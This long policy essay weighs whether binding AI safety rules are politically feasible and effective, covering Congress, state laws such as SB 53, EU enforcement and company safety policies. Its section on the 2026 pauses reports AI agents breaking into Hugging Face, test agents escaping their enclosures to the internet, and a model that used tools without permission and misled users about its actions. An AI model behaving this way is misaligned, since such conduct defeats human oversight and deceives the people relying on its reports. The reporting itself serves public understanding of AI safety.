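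On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to use floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build better ones, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Floor preemption should unite the Democrats, but the industry would gain much less from it, since a company would still have to follow the strictest state's law as well as the federal one.

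### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors paid for campaigns on both sides of the 2026 election, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) gives the amounts raised before the election, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results.

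| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state ones | Stricter rules |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | At least 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The results are weak evidence of which side had more influence. According to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost. The network and its allies spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Both groups largely stayed out of the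 general elections, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result. The campaign against him could still discourage other lawmakers from writing such laws, but it also hurt the industry. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested.

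The politicians who benefit also do not always side with their backers. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, yet he now wants mandatory government reviews. The group also spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules.

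Money is most useful for stopping bills, because a bill has to get through committee, both chambers and the White House, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. A few friendly committee members may be enough to delay or weaken a bill, even if they could never pass their own. This gives Leading the Future an advantage over Public First that the election results don't show.

### What voters want

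Americans consistently tell pollsters that they want AI rules. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to regulate AI for safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In a 2026 Annenberg survey, 65 percent of respondents, and 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll said they were more likely to support a candidate who favored stricter guardrails on AI development.

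Support is lower for a stronger measure, at least when the question mentions China. In October, CNBC's pollsters asked 1,000 registered voters about pausing the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules. According to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, 52 percent favored a pause and 32 percent wanted development to continue so that the United States would not fall behind China. We can't tell how much of the drop from Gallup's 80 percent comes from mentioning China and how much from proposing a pause.

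Exit polls suggest that AI mattered to voters in November. NBC found that 23 percent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor. But Lau and colleagues say the question was about AI and data centers, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centers. The answers therefore can't be used to distinguish voters who opposed a noisy data center near home from those who fear superintelligence.

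Most of the anger was about the data centers themselves, and auditing frontier models would not reduce their water use or noise. Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centers, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in The Conversation. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed a data center in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

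The researchers found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that data centers changed anyone's vote, since people who had already turned against Trump may have come to oppose data centers because he championed them. Respondents to a Wisconsin poll ranked data centers below living costs, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott turned against data centers during the campaign and still lost.

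Candidates who wrote AI laws had mixed results. Bores lost, but Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won seats in the House. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill that the White House opposed, beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Writing AI rules evidently doesn't end a political career in either party, but none of these races is proof that it helps candidates win.

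### Counting votes in the new Congress

NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported on 4 November that Democrats had won both chambers, based on the Associated Press's race calls. The AP then gave them 54 Senate seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). They won those seats too, making the final count 56 to 44. They also have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, though The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) notes that the exact total depended on a recount.

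If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, it needs this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A House majority could lose 41 Democrats and still pass a bill. In the Senate, a bill needs one more Republican for every Democrat who defects. Winning four Republican votes for a disclosure or audit bill is realistic, since nearly every Republican senator voted in 2025 to let states keep their AI laws. But protecting state laws is easier for a Republican than voting to give a federal agency new power. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, though the president could still veto their bills.

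Overriding a veto is much harder and would take the votes of about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, had more than two dozen House members by the end of November. Even if half of them were Republicans, they would provide fewer than half of the 31 votes.

A law therefore depends mostly on Trump until January 2029. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". After meeting Xi in November, he spoke in favor of moderate safety rules. He might sign an audit bill that gave him the preemption he has sought since 2025. Trahan's switch to floor preemption makes her bill easier to pass in the House, but it would remove much of his incentive to sign.

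Democrats could attach a safety rule to a bill that Trump needs, such as one of the 12 that fund the government each year, which he could not veto without risking a shutdown. Supporters of preemption failed when they tried similar tactics with the budget and defense bills, mainly because their proposal was unpopular in both parties. An audit requirement has a better chance. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates.

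From January, Democrats will also be able to investigate without Republican votes. Committees can demand documents and question executives under oath, and members have said they will look into whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hearings could reveal some of what a disclosure rule would, but only after something has gone wrong, and they would not require companies to change their safety practices.

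The objection that American politics will never allow binding rules is therefore too strong for disclosure and audits, though neither is certain to pass. Pre-release approval would be harder to enact, because the White House would have to reverse the position it took in the June order, which explicitly rejected mandatory licensing. A moratorium has almost no chance while Trump is president. He has called the effort to slow AI a conspiracy, so Congress would need to override his veto, which would require 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to defy both him and his base. In CNBC's poll, nearly 55 percent of supporters of his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress wrote the rules, and 27 percent wanted a pause.

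## What happened where binding rules were passed?

Congress has passed no AI safety law, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. Most of these laws require disclosure or audits, although the EU can also take a model off its market. Opponents predicted that such laws would drive companies away, slow research and help China. A few of the laws are now old enough to check those predictions against.

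### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Under the text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to:

1. secure the model against theft, write a safety plan and build a way to shut the model down, all before training began
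2. test before release whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure
3. keep the model off the market if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable
4. hire an independent auditor every year
5. report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

SB 1047 was stricter than an ordinary audit rule but milder than pre-release approval. It would not have required an official to approve a release. But if a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one.

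OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The letter quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". OpenAI raised China only as a reason to prefer federal rules to state ones. Andreessen Horowitz made a broader claim on its website, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Wiener replied that companies could not escape the bill by leaving, because it applied to any developer doing business in California.

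Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he mentioned neither China nor companies leaving. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was being used for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

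Because of the veto, nobody can check the forecasts about SB 1047 directly. They can only be compared with what happened under weaker laws.

### What passed instead

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 calculations, even though Newsom had objected to regulating models by size. It dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits. So he probably objected to SB 1047 mainly because it was so strict.

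The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". To satisfy opponents, lawmakers had dropped a plan to require audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the amended bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

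New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California's law but has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing | Above 10^26 calculations | Above 10^26 calculations |
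| Who has the heaviest duties | Every covered developer | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company decides how strict it is | Company decides how strict it is |
| Limit on release | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | None | None |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
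| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic at about the same level of possible harm as under the FRONTIER Act. The company must also publish a safety report with each new model and protect employees who report dangers. Every three months it normally sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

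New York's requirements are much the same, but large developers must also register with a new state office called DIGIT. Governor Kathy Hochul is considering adding emergency shutdown mechanisms to the law, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it has requirements like California's and adds annual independent audits of whether a company complies, beginning in 2028.

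California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, but in September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with Californian law must register with the state. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would impair their judgment. They can also apply to become an Independent Verification Organization, a status the state grants to those that meet higher standards.

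Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm, so some may choose to hire one. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked them to consider placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

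### Eleven months of SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the leading developers have kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within six weeks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released several stronger models later in the year. Both companies are still based in San Francisco. Lofgren's fear that companies would withhold models from California has not come true under this law.

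That is a weak test of what she said, because she was talking about a bill that could have banned a release. SB 53 also gives a company little reason to move. Its full duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for a violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any developer that has them. Moving would not exempt a developer from New York's law either, because that law covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the location of a developer's headquarters does not by itself decide whether the law applies.

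Compliance costs are harder to judge from outside, since companies don't have to report them. They are probably small, because SB 53 largely made existing practice compulsory. A company can meet its duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card, the document on a model's abilities and risks that the large developers were already producing.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI's published safety plan requires extra safeguards for models that are highly capable at hacking, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model but released it without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that its plan required them only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".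 The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety plan risked only embarrassment. Now it can face a civil penalty under the clause in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). But the company writes the plan, so it can reduce the risk of enforcement by the attorney general by promising less or wording its promises vaguely. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged breach was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

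The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm generally has to be catastrophic. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the year's best-known AI accident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nobody was injured, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to California.

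State officials have meanwhile used other means. A group of 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive business practices law, mainly over harm to children, as Whitford (2026) reported in *Florida first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging deception*.

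It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made anyone safer. California's emergency services office has until 1 January 2027 to send lawmakers its first summary of reported incidents. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge his law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

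### Where governments backed down

Colorado's experience supports the critics better than California's does. Colorado's 2024 law tried to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Governor Jared Polis asked lawmakers to revise it on the day he signed it. They first postponed it until the end of June 2026. In May of that year, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing, they replaced it with a weaker law, so the original never took effect.

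The lawsuits may have hastened this retreat, but Polis had doubts two years before they were filed. The law also affected many employers, schools and hospitals, all of which had reason to complain about the paperwork. SB 53, by contrast, places its main duties on a handful of rich companies, one of which supported it. Colorado's experience shows that a broad law on the use of AI is hard to keep, but it is weak evidence about laws on frontier developers.

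Even a narrow disclosure rule can draw a lawsuit. In December 2025 xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law would force companies to reveal trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by letting companies black out trade secrets in what they publish.

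The EU has also retreated. Its AI Act places the most demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was part of a package meant to make European business more competitive. The technical standards that companies needed were also late, but the EU evidently came to fear what its strict rules would cost.

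The EU relaxed some of its AI rules, but it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine for a company is 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Critics also point out that Europeans have had to wait for some AI products. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after it opened in 180 other countries. Meta's assistant followed in March 2025, a year and a half after its American launch, and Apple held back its AI features for several months. But the companies were dealing mostly with laws other than the AI Act. Google and Meta had to satisfy privacy regulators, and Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began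 only in August 2025, after all three products had arrived.

The delays still show that when a rule affects a product's release, a company launches the product elsewhere first and brings it to the regulated market later. European customers get it a few months late, but the company's development continues as before.

### What Europe can do to a frontier developer

The EU left the rules for general-purpose models in place, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce them. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include biological weapons, hacking and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*,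 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The Commission sent its first formal questions in late August. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, and it can test a model itself if the information isn't enough.

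It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter that urged EU leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced, with tests, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter's signatories worried that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which favors strong regulation.

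Four months of questions cannot show whether the EU would block a leading American model. If it did, that would test the market and China objections much better than anything so far, because the company would lose a lot of revenue for the sake of safety.

### How one market's rules reach other countries

A company that faces a rule in one market can leave, make a separate version for that market, or follow the rule everywhere. It will leave if complying costs more than the profit it makes there. Otherwise it will choose the cheaper of the other two options. When a market is too large to leave and a separate version costs too much, the company follows that market's rules worldwide, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect".

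Rules on frontier models fit this pattern because a developer trains a model once and sells it in many places. If a law requires the developer to protect the model's weights from theft or to test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, that work also covers customers in Texas and Japan. But a company can comply with a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI by showing the message only to European users.

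OpenAI's conduct in 2025 fits the theory. It announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. A week later it sent California a letter asking the state to treat companies that had signed the code as complying with state law. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), said the code already contained requirements like those California was considering. OpenAI had an interest in avoiding extra state rules, so it may have exaggerated the similarity. But it would hardly have offered to follow the European code in California if it had found the code ruinous.

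Legislatures also copy each other. Hochul said that New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. New York adopted California's thresholds and some of its key definitions. A federal law could stop this spread by overriding state rules.

A jurisdiction has little influence over companies that don't need its market. Lehane told Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from burdens on their American competitors. In principle, New York's law covers a large Chinese developer that offers a frontier model in the state. But DeepSeek trained R1 with about one twenty-fifth of the law's compute threshold, so the law would not have covered that model. The EU can deny a Chinese company access to its market, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already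 downloaded. Lehane was right that the rules would bind American companies more tightly, but a duty to publish a safety plan is too small a burden to affect who leads in AI.

### Why a slowdown would be a different test

None of these laws limits how much computing a company may use or how capable its models may become, so they don't show what would happen if a government told California's AI companies to stop training. But the state's disclosure law has been in force for most of a year while its companies stayed at the frontier, which is some evidence against the claim that any binding rule will cripple American AI.

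A moratorium would give a frontier developer more reason to leave a jurisdiction than a disclosure rule does. Complying with a disclosure rule worldwide costs the developer very little, but a worldwide moratorium would mean giving up its main business, so it might prefer to lose one state, or even the whole European market. Only a rule that covered most of the places where a company could train and sell its models would remove that option. A state law cannot cover that much, and an American federal law would still leave out China.

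The laws that passed are also an unrepresentative sample. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which could have blocked a model's release, and lawmakers removed audits from its successor, SB 53. Colorado and the EU weakened or delayed their broadest rules before companies had to obey them. The rules that remain are mostly ones the industry could tolerate, so the calm under SB 53 does not show that companies would react as calmly to SB 1047, let alone to a moratorium.

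## Does competition make companies weaken their own safety rules?

SB 53 makes large developers follow their own safety plans, but they decide how much to promise in them. According to the market objection, competition will push companies to promise less. If that is right, voluntary commitments are unreliable, and so is a disclosure rule that depends on them. A fixed requirement, such as a compulsory test before release or a moratorium, applies regardless of what companies promise.

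### Who pays for caution

Safety work can take up a lot of computing power that could be used for something else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began monitoring its most capable models much more closely while they worked. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

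A careful company pays the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, because fewer accidents also help its rivals and the public. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a company $100 million and makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth $40 million to each of five developers. A company that tests alone loses $60 million and may also lose customers who won't wait. If all five test, each pays $100 million and gets $200 million in benefits.

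The clearest evidence for this objection would be a company dropping a safeguard because of its rivals, especially just after losing business to them. A company that kept costly safeguards while losing customers would be evidence against it. Real cases are harder to interpret. A company may drop a rule because it was badly designed, or stop work because an accident left it little choice.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

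In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

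Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it roughly defines as ones that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
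- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither situation looks likely soon. In November 2026, the leading models had similar scores on the Artificial Analysis index: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). With rivals that close, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that it was the sole leader. A single careless competitor would also release Anthropic from the other promise. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, published in July.

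The change is strong evidence for the market objection, since Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". But Anthropic did not make the change because it had lost customers. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it had already introduced safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, at a cost it considered reasonable.

In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't strongly claim they were safe, but the results didn't prove them dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they end. Washington had also lost interest in regulation, and some of the planned safeguards might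 be impossible for one company alone. The think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

A company with no rivals would have had the same trouble with the tests and with RAND's standard, so competition explains only part of the change. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming its competitors, because it wants to keep training. Under the new policy, however, Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review some of these reports. Outsiders will learn more about what the company is doing, but they can't stop it.

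### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change that made testing for disinformation voluntary.

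These conditions would stop OpenAI from simply copying a reckless rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Such clauses could also set off a chain in which one company lowers its safeguards slightly in response to a careless rival, and a third company with a similar clause cites both and does the same.

A company can also weaken its safety plan without changing the text. OpenAI's narrow reading of its plan in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex may be an example. Nothing public shows that competition was the reason, though an earlier release is an obvious benefit of a narrow reading.

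### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second. Those figures imply that revenue grew nearly 150 percent in the second quarter, so growth slowed sharply in the third.

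Anthropic has also committed to about $450 billion in cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi. That comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could strain the company's finances, because many of its costs are fixed while its customers mostly pay by use.

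This makes a long slowdown far more dangerous to the company than a short one. Anthropic expects one supplier, SpaceXAI, to finish delivering its promised capacity in December, after which that capacity alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month. A company that pauses training can use some of its chips to serve customers, but only if it has enough customers, and it might not if rivals released better models during the pause.

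Anthropic has some protection from investors who want it to hurry. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders won't be able to outvote them on those matters. It is also a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests some investors might value the shares less for that reason.

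Even so, by thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. It plans to use AI to build better AI and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. The founders hold the deciding votes, so they can't blame shareholders for this choice. They seem to believe that falling behind would defeat the company's purpose, as one would expect of a careful company if the market objection is right.

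### The pauses of 2026

Despite this pressure, companies halted some AI work several times in 2026. Most of the stoppages affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success.

| What stopped | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
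| Anthropic's higher-risk training | Incidents in which its test models got into outside systems | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| The release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in the company's safety tests | OpenAI dropped this version and released a successor nearly two months later |

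Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His statement is weaker evidence, because a company can blame safety concerns for a delay that has other causes.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its August pause but gave no figure. The pause lasted two weeks, but the company did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar progress at other companies, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. He evidently still felt competitive pressure during the slowdown.

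But the pause did OpenAI no obvious commercial harm. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, and thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter. He attributes this to Anthropic's unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and the quality of Astra. He doesn't list Anthropic's own training pause as a cause. Customers buy models that are already released, so a few weeks without training have no immediate effect on sales.

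The September pause stopped more of OpenAI's work but was shorter. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, but announced this only three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, who had found other flaws in an earlier review, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those. A company ends a voluntary pause when it decides that it's safe to go on, and the public could not check OpenAI's decision.

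Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more, because this time customers had to wait for the successor. While they waited, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and cut its standard prices by 20 percent, but the model still came second on the index. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 would have kept OpenAI in the lead.

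Investors continued to back OpenAI. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its share offering until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Press reports in late September had put the target valuation at about $1.4 trillion. The lower figure may reflect the company's safety troubles, but it could just as well reflect stronger rivals or a change in market sentiment.

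Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the market objection, because OpenAI gave up a planned product before it harmed any customer. But the model's faults would also have made it a worse product. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Few businesses would want to give such a model access to their accounts. OpenAI could also use the underlying model for further training, so it didn't waste everything it had spent.

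The companies paused training after security incidents they could hardly ignore. The pauses show that competition doesn't force a company to keep training after an accident, but they give little evidence about whether it would stop for a danger before it caused harm, as Anthropic's old promise was meant to ensure. The pauses also lasted only weeks, and no company has yet tested how several months of restraint would affect its business.

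### What makes caution pay

GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly on a quality that business customers want. These customers also want protection against data theft and an accurate record of an agent's actions, so competition for their business should improve this kind of safety. It won't do much about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because preventing that doesn't improve the service ordinary customers get.

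Companies also copy each other's precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and some companies later followed Anthropic in adding filters against biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", the opposite of the race to the bottom that Amodei fears. It worked while the precautions were a fairly small burden. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it expected the next precautions to be much more burdensome, so a race to the top may turn into a race to the bottom as the burden grows.

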